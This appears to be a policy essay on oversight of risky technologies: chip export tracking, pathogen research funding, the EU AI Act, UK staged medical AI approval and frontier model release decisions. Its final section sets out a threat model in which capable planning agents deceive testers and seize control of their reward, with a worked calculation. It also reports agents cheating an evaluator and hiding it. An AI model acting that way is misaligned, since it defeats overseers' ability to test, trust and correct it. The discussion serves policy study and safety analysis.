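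Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that allegedly diverted chips to China. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) draws on *New York Times* reporting to describe how Megaspeed obtained the chips. In late 2023 the United States barred sales of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later, a new Singapore company took over Megaspeed, and four days after that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers, had never run a data centre, and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then signed the Chinese technology company Alibaba as a customer, raised billions of dollars, and spent billions on chips. Suppliers needed no licence to ship them because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper.

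Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. McGuire thinks the affair shows at least a massive compliance failure at Nvidia, and the danger of leaving enforcement to private companies. Huang said he had not known at the time of any diversion by Megaspeed. When senators asked him how many chips Megaspeed had received, he did not say, so nobody outside the companies can yet estimate the scale of the problem.

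On 16 November 2026 the US government began requiring a licence for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule lets officials examine a buyer before the chips leave, but not track where the chips go afterwards.

### Proposals to make chips report their location

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to try to fill that gap. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips that lets officials reliably verify whether anyone has diverted them. The requirement applies only "to the maximum extent practicable". Commerce could choose software, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits at the customer's site.

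The most demanding option is a ping, in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond must come from less than about 150 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing cannot pass this test with a server in Singapore, as long as nobody has copied the secret key that identifies it. But a slow reply might mean either that the chip has moved or only that the network is busy. Regulators would have to decide in advance how many late or missing replies justify an inspection.

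In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when journalists asked it to confirm Foster's account.

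Nvidia's own products now weaken the objection. In May 2026 it made Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for large groups of chips, generally available for free, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). On 30 November it said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the service. The software verifies each chip's identity and location for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). This shows that cooperative customers can report where their chips are. It would be harder to track chips held by a smuggler, who would try to disable or deceive the software.

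DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have commercial reasons to verify location, but warns that a government mandate would make American technology look as if Washington controlled it, and that foreign customers might then doubt its security and privacy. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argued that the proposal was not viable and risked doing more harm than good.

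Supporters reply that the bill requires very little information. The CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety advocacy group, points out that data centre operators already record the power use and temperature of each chip, which can reveal when a company is training a model. By comparison, checking that a chip is still within 50 miles of where it should be is a small intrusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill requires no satellite tracking and no "kill switch" for disabling chips remotely.

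This answers most of the privacy objection, provided that officials collect only location and use it only for export control. It also means that, under the bill, if a chip stopped replying, officials could investigate, fine the exporter or refuse the customer more chips, but they could not turn it off. A smuggler who needed only one large shipment might accept those consequences.

Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal background, thinks the bill is too weak. Periodic audits give a company time to hide or move things before inspectors arrive, so she wants visits to be random or at very short notice. She also thinks the deadlines are too long for a technology that changes so fast. Her point about audits is persuasive, because the bill lets Commerce choose audits instead of location signals.

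By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. In July its supporters had moved to add it and two other export measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chair, gave the last approval the sponsors needed (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). McGuire expected all three measures to pass by the end of the year. Until they do, no statute requires exported chips to report their location, and once they pass, Commerce would have up to a year to impose the requirement.

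A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. In his opening statement, published in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A location check would correctly place a chip in Malaysia even if a Chinese developer was using it remotely. The November rule prohibits Chinese companies from renting large quantities of chips they are not allowed to buy, but enforcing it requires checking cloud companies' customers. Chips are still easier to track than published model weights, which anyone can copy without the developer knowing.

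### Oversight as a condition of pathogen funding

The US government pays for much of the country's research on dangerous pathogens, so it can supervise laboratories by attaching conditions to its funding. In May 2024 the White House science office published a policy, to take effect a year later, on two categories of research. Category 1 covers experiments with listed pathogens and toxins that could produce specified dangerous results, such as making a pathogen resistant to treatment. Category 2 covers work that could reasonably be expected to create or enhance a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic.

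The review starts with the lead scientist, who must judge whether a project falls into either category. A committee at the scientist's institution then checks that judgement. If the project qualifies, the institution weighs its risks and benefits and drafts a plan to reduce the risks, which the funding agency must approve before the work goes ahead. Category 2 projects also need a review by the government department that would fund them. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding.

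Under conditional approval, reviewers can accept a dangerous experiment only if its likely benefits justify the risk and someone can supervise it properly. They can still reject a well-supervised experiment because it is too dangerous.

On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed the executive order "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research". It directed agencies to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more harmful or more transmissible, in "countries of concern" such as China and in any other country without enough oversight to ensure compliance with American standards. It also directed them to end funding for other life-science research in those countries that could reasonably threaten public health or national security.

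For the second group of countries, an agency can refuse because supervision is lacking, without having to show that a laboratory has had an accident or misused its results. As under the Basle standards, a careful applicant may lose out through no fault of its own. But the order applies this test only to research that is already dangerous, so it is close to the conditional version of the principle.

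Inside the United States, the order suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy replaced the 2024 policy. The replacement was to include stronger independent oversight, audits and enforcement, and a violation could make an institution ineligible for federal life-science grants for up to five years. In mid-2025, the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, asked grant holders to identify projects that the order might cover. The White House missed its 120-day deadline for the new policy in September 2025. A pause that depends on a future policy can become an indefinite refusal if nobody finishes the policy, even for work that a laboratory could supervise well.

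Evidence that such reviews prevent misuse is weak. They examine proposals, so they are better suited to catching a risky plan than a scientist who secretly does something else. The 2024 process also relies on scientists to recognise when their own work is dangerous, so a project that its lead scientist misclassifies may never get a full review. Audits would help with both problems, but only in laboratories that auditors can enter.

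Withholding grants also has no direct effect on a laboratory that doesn't need them. The order called for a separate strategy on research without federal funding, where the government may lack the power to impose the same conditions. The leading AI developers pay for most of their own research, so a government would need legal power to refuse their projects that cannot be supervised.

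## AI products under oversight and monitoring rules in Europe and Britain

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a company that sells AI for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring, must design it so that people can oversee it, and must keep monitoring it after the sale. Britain has no such statute, but in October 2026 its government accepted the recommendations of a commission that wants hospitals to use new medical AI early, under close supervision, while the makers gather evidence for full approval.

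### The duties on high-risk systems

The Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are parts of products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices (Annex I). Others are standalone systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams. In the Act's terms, the provider is the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

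Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine suggests. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The provider can build oversight measures into the product or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

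Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The deployer must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data, some of it from deployers, on how the system performs throughout its life, and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The provider of a recruitment system that gathers data from hundreds of employers may detect a fault that none of them could see alone.

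### The dates after the 2026 amendments

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties on providers and deployers now start on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to finish technical standards for the Act. A provider that follows a published standard will be presumed to comply, so the standards will do much to settle what "effective" oversight means.

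It is less clear whether the delay covers Article 72. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* describes the delay as covering Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain Articles 14 and 26, and notes that other obligations keep their dates unless the amendments specifically address them. Article 72 is in the ninth chapter, so on a literal reading its duty to monitor may already apply. But that duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are in Section 1, so Article 72 will have little practical effect until those rules apply.

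A system already on the market when the Act's duties begin has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities have their own final deadline. A company could therefore start selling a hiring tool in 2026 and keep selling an unchanged version for years without meeting Article 14.

### A hiring tool that nobody can oversee

Suppose a company plans to launch an AI system in 2028 that reads job applications, scores the candidates and rejects the lowest 80 percent before a recruiter sees any applications. The system gives no reasons, and the recruiter cannot open the rejected applications. Nobody has shown that the system rejects the wrong people, but employers would not notice if it did.

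The tool is high-risk because Annex III covers software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, but this exemption does not cover systems that profile people, as this tool does.

No public authority has to approve a hiring tool before it goes on sale. Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, the provider assesses its own product, signs a declaration that it complies, attaches the CE mark and registers it in an EU database. An honest provider could not sign the declaration for a tool that conceals rejections from recruiters, because recruiters cannot reverse rejections they cannot see. An importer or distributor with reason to believe the tool breaks the rules must not supply it (Articles 23 and 24), and an employer would struggle to find anyone who could oversee it as Article 26 requires. All of these checks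 depend on companies that want to sell or use the tool.

A public body can remove the tool from the market once it is on sale. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, market surveillance authorities in each member state enforce the rules for AI systems, while the EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. An authority would normally proceed under Article 79, starting when it has "sufficient reason to consider" that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 79*. EU product law defines such a risk as a potential for harm beyond what is reasonable for the product's purpose, so the authority need not show that the tool has harmed anyone. A complaint from a rejected candidate might be enough to start an inquiry.

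The authority then evaluates the tool against all the Act's requirements, including Article 14. If the tool fails, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company does not comply, the authority can restrict or prohibit the tool in its own country and must notify the other member states, according to the European Commission's summary, *Article 79*. If neither another authority nor the Commission objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other member states must apply it too.

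If nobody can oversee a hiring tool, a national authority can therefore find under Article 79 that it breaches Article 14 and take it off the market. Proving that the tool ranks candidates accurately would not be a defence, because Article 14 has no exception for accurate systems. This is close to the strict version of the principle, but it applies only to uses that legislators have already judged high-stakes.

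The process is weak at the start because the authority must suspect a risk before it evaluates the tool, and a tool that hides its rejections produces few signs of trouble. It may be easier to act under Article 83, which covers formal faults. The European Commission's *Article 83* includes among these a missing CE mark, a failure to register and unavailable technical documentation. If the provider doesn't fix the fault in time, the authority can remove the system without deciding whether anyone could oversee it.

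Now suppose the company adds a screen that shows the rejected applications and a button for overruling the software. The tool probably satisfies Article 14, but recruiters with 500 applications to process may never press the button. Under Article 82, if a system complies with the Act but still presents a risk, the authority can require the company to remove that risk (Springlex, *Article 82 Compliant AI systems which present a risk*). The authority would then need evidence of how recruiters behave as well as how the screen is designed.

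### How often people catch the errors

Experiments give good reason to doubt that the stop button would be enough. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates for 16 occupations, with recommendations from a simulated AI. People who had no AI, or an AI without racial preferences, chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, people followed it up to 90 percent of the time, and some did so even when they thought poorly of its advice. The hiring decisions were not real, but the task was close to the one Article 14 would give a recruiter.

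Expertise protects against automation bias less than one might hope. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
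|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced group, which was small, graded fewer than half of the scans correctly when the suggestion was wrong. These specialists were doing their usual work, could see the scans, and were free to disagree with the suggestion.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people outperformed the AI, but adding a person tended to make decisions worse when the AI was stronger. Oversight of individual decisions therefore seems least promising for the most capable systems, although an employer cannot tell from a low average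 error rate which errors a person might still catch.

People sometimes do catch a machine's mistakes. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied an American child-welfare hotline where a technical fault made the software display some risk scores wrongly. Staff were more likely to overrule the wrong scores than the right ones. They also had information from the calls and official records, which may be why they did better than the people in the laboratory. A recruiter who sees only a CV and a score has much less information to check the score against.

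The experiments mostly test whether a person can spot an error in a single case, but some errors show up only in the totals. Suppose the hiring tool shortlists 20 percent of 1,000 men and 15 percent of 1,000 women. No single rejection would look suspicious, but a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. The analysis that Article 72 requires could detect the gap, which a recruiter reviewing individual applications would miss. The provider would then have to investigate whether it had an innocent explanation, as it might. The analysis would be less useful for checking whether the tool rejects good candidates, because employers never learn how those people would have done the job.

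### Proving that oversight works before adopting an algorithm

The public-policy scholar Ben Green drew a stronger conclusion from earlier evidence of this kind. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies make matters worse by giving governments an excuse to adopt faulty algorithms and by letting agencies and vendors shift blame to the front-line workers who nominally made the decisions.

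Green proposed two steps before a public agency adopts an algorithm. First, the agency would have to justify using one at all and provide empirical evidence that any human oversight it plans to rely on works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

A city council that wanted the hiring tool could test fairly easily whether its recruiters catch the tool's mistakes. It could plant known mistakes in a set of old applications, give them to the recruiters along with the tool's scores, and count how many they corrected. If they corrected only one in five, the council could not cite their review as a safeguard. The AI Act requires less. Under Article 27, public bodies must assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights, and the assessment must describe their human oversight but need not show that it catches mistakes.

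Green's rule, like the presumptive version, puts the burden of proof on the agency. Its main drawback is delay, which matters if the algorithm would be an improvement. The people who now sort applications by hand also have biases, and nobody makes a council prove that their supervisors catch them. Under Green's first step, an agency could argue that the algorithm is better than current practice even with weak oversight. A test with planted errors may overstate how well recruiters catch mistakes, because those who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual. The proposal also covers only government, while most hiring tools go to private employers.

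Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, doubted the value of a human in the loop and suggested that retaining overall accountability mattered more. That would meet Green's complaint about blame, because a senior manager who must answer for an AI system has a reason to pay for proper checks and cannot blame a clerk. But accountability alone would not reveal failures, so a bank would still need a way to detect them before customers lost money.

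### Staged authorisation in British healthcare

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. Two NHS doctors, Alastair Denniston and Henrietta Hughes, led the commission. It heard from more than 12,000 people and reported on 10 September 2026, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026).

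The commission thought the existing rules suited products that stay much the same after approval, but AI products may change quickly and perform differently from one hospital to another. It also found that many manufacturers register their AI software themselves as Class I, the lowest-risk category of device, so regulators know little about its risks and benefits. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the commission thought some of these products might need a check by someone other than the manufacturer before use. The EU's rules for hiring tools have the same gap, because the provider assesses its own product.

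Its best-known recommendation is staged authorisation, which the MHRA compares to the L-plates on learner drivers' cars. A new model would start in a limited deployment, under close supervision and tight restrictions. HTN adds that manufacturers might have to work with hospitals that can show they are ready for AI, apply extra risk controls and gather evidence towards full authorisation. A model that proved safe and effective in real use would earn a fuller authorisation. Monitoring would continue for as long as the device was in use, and the MHRA would gain stronger enforcement powers, including fines.

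A device would advance based on its performance with real patients, but the announcement sets no minimum number of patients, minimum trial length or maximum error rate. Those numbers will determine how strict the scheme is. If the MHRA leaves them open until a popular product is waiting to advance, it will be under pressure to set limits that the product can meet.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026), but this did not create the learner stage. *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the government will "explore" staged pathways, and that a full plan for carrying out the recommendations is due by spring 2027. Draft guidance on how manufacturers may change a device after approval was due by December 2026. The MHRA will also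 consult in 2027 on which AI products count as medical devices and how to classify them, according to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026).

The monitoring work has started sooner. The MHRA has opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, a programme in which developers, regulators and hospitals test ways of regulating medical AI. This phase focuses on monitoring products after they are sold, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026).

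Industry has been supportive. techUK, which represents technology companies, had already asked the MHRA to define what it expects of monitoring for AI that changes over time, including how to detect declining performance and when to issue an alert. ABHI, a health technology trade association, welcomed the prospect of predictable rules. Haris Shuaib, chief executive of Newton's Tree, which monitors AI for the NHS, said that AI systems' performance can change once they are in routine use. His company stands to gain from more monitoring, but others with less at stake have made the same point.

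### Who does the monitoring and who pays

The commission divides the work more clearly than the bill does. Manufacturers would report more regularly on how their devices perform, and hospitals would assess their own readiness and run the necessary controls. Contracts between them would record each side's commitments. According to HTN, the commission wanted to avoid leaving front-line staff "carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". Because a contract can assign the cost to either side, a small hospital negotiating with a large manufacturer may end up with most of it.

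Hugh Harvey, a doctor who writes about medical AI, thinks conditional authorisation could benefit patients and developers only if the monitoring is properly enforced and funded. In *Sharp focus*, Harvey (2026) warns that a model can do well at one hospital and worse at another with different patients or data, and that the decline can go unnoticed for months. Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, the charity that supplied much of the commission's research, said the real test was whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems for the job. In *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, a response to an earlier advisory report, the UK government accepted only "in principle" that the regulator, the MHRA, should have a long-term funding commitment for regulating medical AI.

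Some of the cost of monitoring is unavoidable because a single hospital often sees too few cases to detect a change in performance. Suppose an AI system that reads breast scans normally misses 10 percent of cancers, and a change of scanner raises that to 15 percent. A hospital that sees 80 cancers a year would expect 12 misses instead of 8. Chance alone would produce 12 or more misses about one year in ten, so the hospital could not be confident that the system had got worse. If ten hospitals with the same scanner pooled their results, the rise from 80 misses to 120 would be unmistakable. Someone would have to pay to collect those results in a common format and to follow up patients whose scans looked clear. The manufacturer could do it, but it would then control the evidence of its own product's failures.

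### When a supervised trial is better than refusal

Staged authorisation is useful when there is little evidence about a product, but it requires supervision from the first day. The insurer's payment system described earlier would be a natural candidate because, although it has had only one week of testing, two clerks can cancel any payment. The regulator would learn nothing from a year of use of the waterworks program, since nobody can monitor it after it is sold. A regulator that offers a learner stage still has to refuse products that nobody can supervise during that stage.

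Article 60 of the EU's AI Act lets a provider test an Annex III system, such as a hiring tool, in real conditions before putting it on the market. A market surveillance authority must approve the plan, though 30 days without a reply generally counts as approval. The test can last six months and be extended once for another six, and people must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A hiring tool that hides its rejections from recruiters could not meet that condition, but its maker could redesign it to show them and then find out how often recruiters intervene.

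Early errors must also be small enough to correct. If an AI system flags possible strokes and a radiologist still reads every scan, a stroke the system misses need not harm the patient, provided that the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's answer. If the system sends patients home without anyone else examining them, a learner stage only limits how many people it can injure. Such a deployment may be acceptable where patients would otherwise get no care, but the regulator should then justify it on those grounds rather than by citing supervision.

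Detecting rare harms requires large trials. If a device treats n patients without a serious failure, we can be 95 percent confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. A device with no serious failures in 3,000 patients could therefore still have a failure rate of one in 1,000. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000, a hospital group would have to follow about 30,000 patients and be able to recognise any failures. A learner stage of a few months at two or three hospitals could reveal common faults but would provide little evidence about rare ones.

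Results from the hospitals that take part may also be too favourable. The commission would choose hospitals that are ready for AI, which is sensible for the safety of the first patients, but these will probably have better data and more specialist staff than the hospitals that buy the device later. As Harvey warned, performance at the first hospital may not carry over to the next. The MHRA could address this by requiring a middle stage in more ordinary hospitals before full authorisation, though this would delay authorisation. The MHRA would also have to decide how much a manufacturer may change a model before the earlier evidence no longer counts.

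The MHRA must be prepared to end a trial, even though withdrawing a device that hospitals have built into their daily work may disrupt patients' care. Before the first patient is treated, it could specify which results would stop a deployment and require each hospital to keep enough staff to work without the device. Keeping those staff would make the learner stage more expensive and give some hospitals less reason to join, since saving staff time is one of the main attractions of medical AI.

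## Decisions to block or hold back frontier AI models

In June 2026 the US government and the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI each published a plan for handling frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Only Anthropic's plan would let a government block a model. None of the three plans makes a lack of supervision a sufficient reason for refusal, and neither do the rules in the EU and Britain. Developers have come closer to refusing AI that cannot be supervised in their own decisions, most clearly when OpenAI halted work on its strongest models for eleven days that autumn.

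### Who may say no

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) sets out the company's proposal. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) appeared on 2 June, the day President Trump signed an executive order published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The EU's AI Act already places duties on the makers of general-purpose models. In Britain, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said in December that independent tests before release should not be legally required, according to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026).

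| | Who could stop a release | Trigger | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's proposal | A US agency, perhaps only through a court | Missing or inadequate evaluations, or a finding of "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" | Unproven safety, or shown risk |
| OpenAI's proposal | Only the developer | None, because the government's tester may not "approve or block deployments" | None |
| US executive order | Only the developer, under this order | None, because developers take part in a "voluntary framework" | None |
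| EU AI Act | The European Commission, usually after release | "Serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk", or a breach of duties | Shown risk, or failure to comply |
| Britain | Only the developer | None | None |

### Anthropic's four violations

Anthropic had supported state laws that make developers describe their safety practices, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of its new proposals, argued that transparency was no longer enough. The proposed framework would cover companies that train models using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could worsen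 the other three. An independent evaluator would then review each company's assessment.

A government agency could act if it found one of four violations:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The developer or the evaluator found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with their safeguards working.

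A model's safety remains unproven when reports are missing, the evaluator is poor or access is too limited. A developer that denied access would also be withholding information. A finding of significant risk comes closer to showing that the product is harmful, although the catastrophe has not happened yet.

Suppose a company wants to sell an AI agent that banks will run in their own sealed data centres, where the company cannot see it. A qualified evaluator with full access finds no serious danger in tests, but reports that nobody would notice if the agent later behaved differently. Anthropic suggests that, to prevent overreach, the agency should act only on the listed violations and never on its own assessment of risk, so it could not refuse the deployment on that ground. The evaluator, however, could count the lack of monitoring towards the risk that remains after safeguards. The weight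 given to supervision would then depend on which evaluator the company had hired, unless the agency told all evaluators how to treat it.

In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares the scheme to aviation safety. He writes that frontier models should be tested as aeroplanes are, and that their release should be "blocked or reversed" if they fall short. The framework looks looser than that. A developer would publish its test results when it deployed a model, and the agency would then look for violations. It could seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer had corrected the violation and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. A dangerous model could therefore reach customers before the agency had reviewed it, and except in extreme cases the agency could seek to block only the developer's later models.

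### Tests without a veto

OpenAI wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, to test the most capable models before public release, once CAISI has the staff and equipment. CAISI could recommend changes, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The US Federal Reserve has the opposite rule for foreign banks, whose applications it may reject if information doesn't arrive in time. In those cases the applicant is usually the one who is late, so OpenAI has some reason to treat government delays differently. But under its proposal, a model that was unusually hard to test would also be more likely to be released untested.

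In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary on OpenAI's document, Khan (2026) similarly argued that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed. OpenAI also wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Khan warned that if Congress did this before CAISI had working methods, the state laws would be gone with nothing effective in their place.

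The one real refusal in OpenAI's plan is a proposed ban by federal agencies on using frontier systems on government devices if those systems had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. The government would be refusing them as a customer because their safety was unproven.

Under the executive order, a developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the scheme covers, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. The order also says that nothing in this part authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and government departments keep any powers they have under other laws.

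Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in a letter to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, presumably because it could not quickly tell which users were foreign.

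*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government had not published the order either. Outsiders therefore could not tell which ground it rested on. A US court set aside the SEC's refusal of Grayscale's bitcoin fund because the agency had not justified treating it differently from similar funds. Nobody could argue this about an order whose reasons are secret. Anthropic's list of four violations may be too narrow, but it would at least let a developer know which violation it had to answer.

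### Duties in Europe and reluctance in Britain

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The provider needs no permission to release the model. Under Article 93, the European Commission may ask the provider to reduce a risk if the Commission's own evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It may also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a provider that ignores the request.

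The Commission might decide that a provider who cannot see how people use a model has not reduced the model's risks enough. The formal ground would then be a breach of duty.

The EU's voluntary code of practice is stricter about the burden of proof. Developers who sign it promise to proceed with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable, so a developer left in doubt should hold back. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, drew on the code to write a sample safety framework for an imaginary developer. The code's weakness is that developers judge their own models, much as the maker of a hiring tool certifies its own compliance.

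Reynolds's objection to a British law was about bargaining power. He told the BBC on 6 December that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it legislated, and that no country could pass such a law on its own. The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had just called for testing before release to become the norm. In September the AI minister, Narayan, had been less definite, telling Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). Byrne maintains that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

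Reynolds has the same problem as a country deciding whether to admit a badly supervised foreign bank, except that Britain could do without one bank more easily than without the leading AI models. Europe's experience counts somewhat against Reynolds. American developers have signed the EU's code, and OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to cover models that come under the AI Act. But the EU is a larger market and does not make developers wait for permission, so its experience cannot show how they would respond if Britain made them wait.

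### The case for never building some agents

Each of these schemes depends on somebody testing a model and trusting the results. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argued that test results should not be trusted for long-term planning agents, which choose plans by how well they expect each one to serve a goal over a long period. If such an agent plans far better than people do, and people can withhold the reward it is pursuing, it has a strong incentive to take away their control. Tests are unlikely to reveal this tendency. Cohen and colleagues concluded that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

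A calculation shows why the tests would mislead. Suppose an agent earns a point each day its overseers approve of its work, and expects 90 points over the next 100 days if it behaves. Seizing control of the scoring would bring all 100 points, and a failed attempt would bring none. An attempt that succeeds with probability p is worth 100p points on average, so the agent behaves as long as p is below 0.9. In a secure laboratory where p is 0.2, it looks obedient. To learn what it would do when p is 0.95, the testers would have to give it a real 95 percent chance of escaping their control, or make it believe it had one.

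Cohen and colleagues would refuse such an agent because nobody could prove it safe. The agent would gain by deceiving whoever watched it, so supervision would fail too. Their rule is stricter than the presumptive version of the principle because it would stop the developer before there was anything to deploy, and the developer could not overturn the decision with better evidence.

One reply is that today's models are not agents of this kind, because developers first train them to predict text and only afterwards to earn rewards. Distant rewards may therefore not affect their behavior as the calculation assumes. But this difference may be shrinking. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on hard problems for long periods. Its persistence gave it more chances to do things nobody wanted. A limited number of staff used the model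 and saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access.

Both sides can cite this episode. The tests missed the failures, as Cohen and colleagues would expect, but supervised use then exposed them, and OpenAI was able to stop, write new tests and improve the model. Cohen and colleagues could answer that staff caught these failures only because the model was not yet good enough at hiding them. More worryingly, Rosenbacke and colleagues mention that agents in OpenAI's evaluations cheated an evaluator and tried to conceal it.

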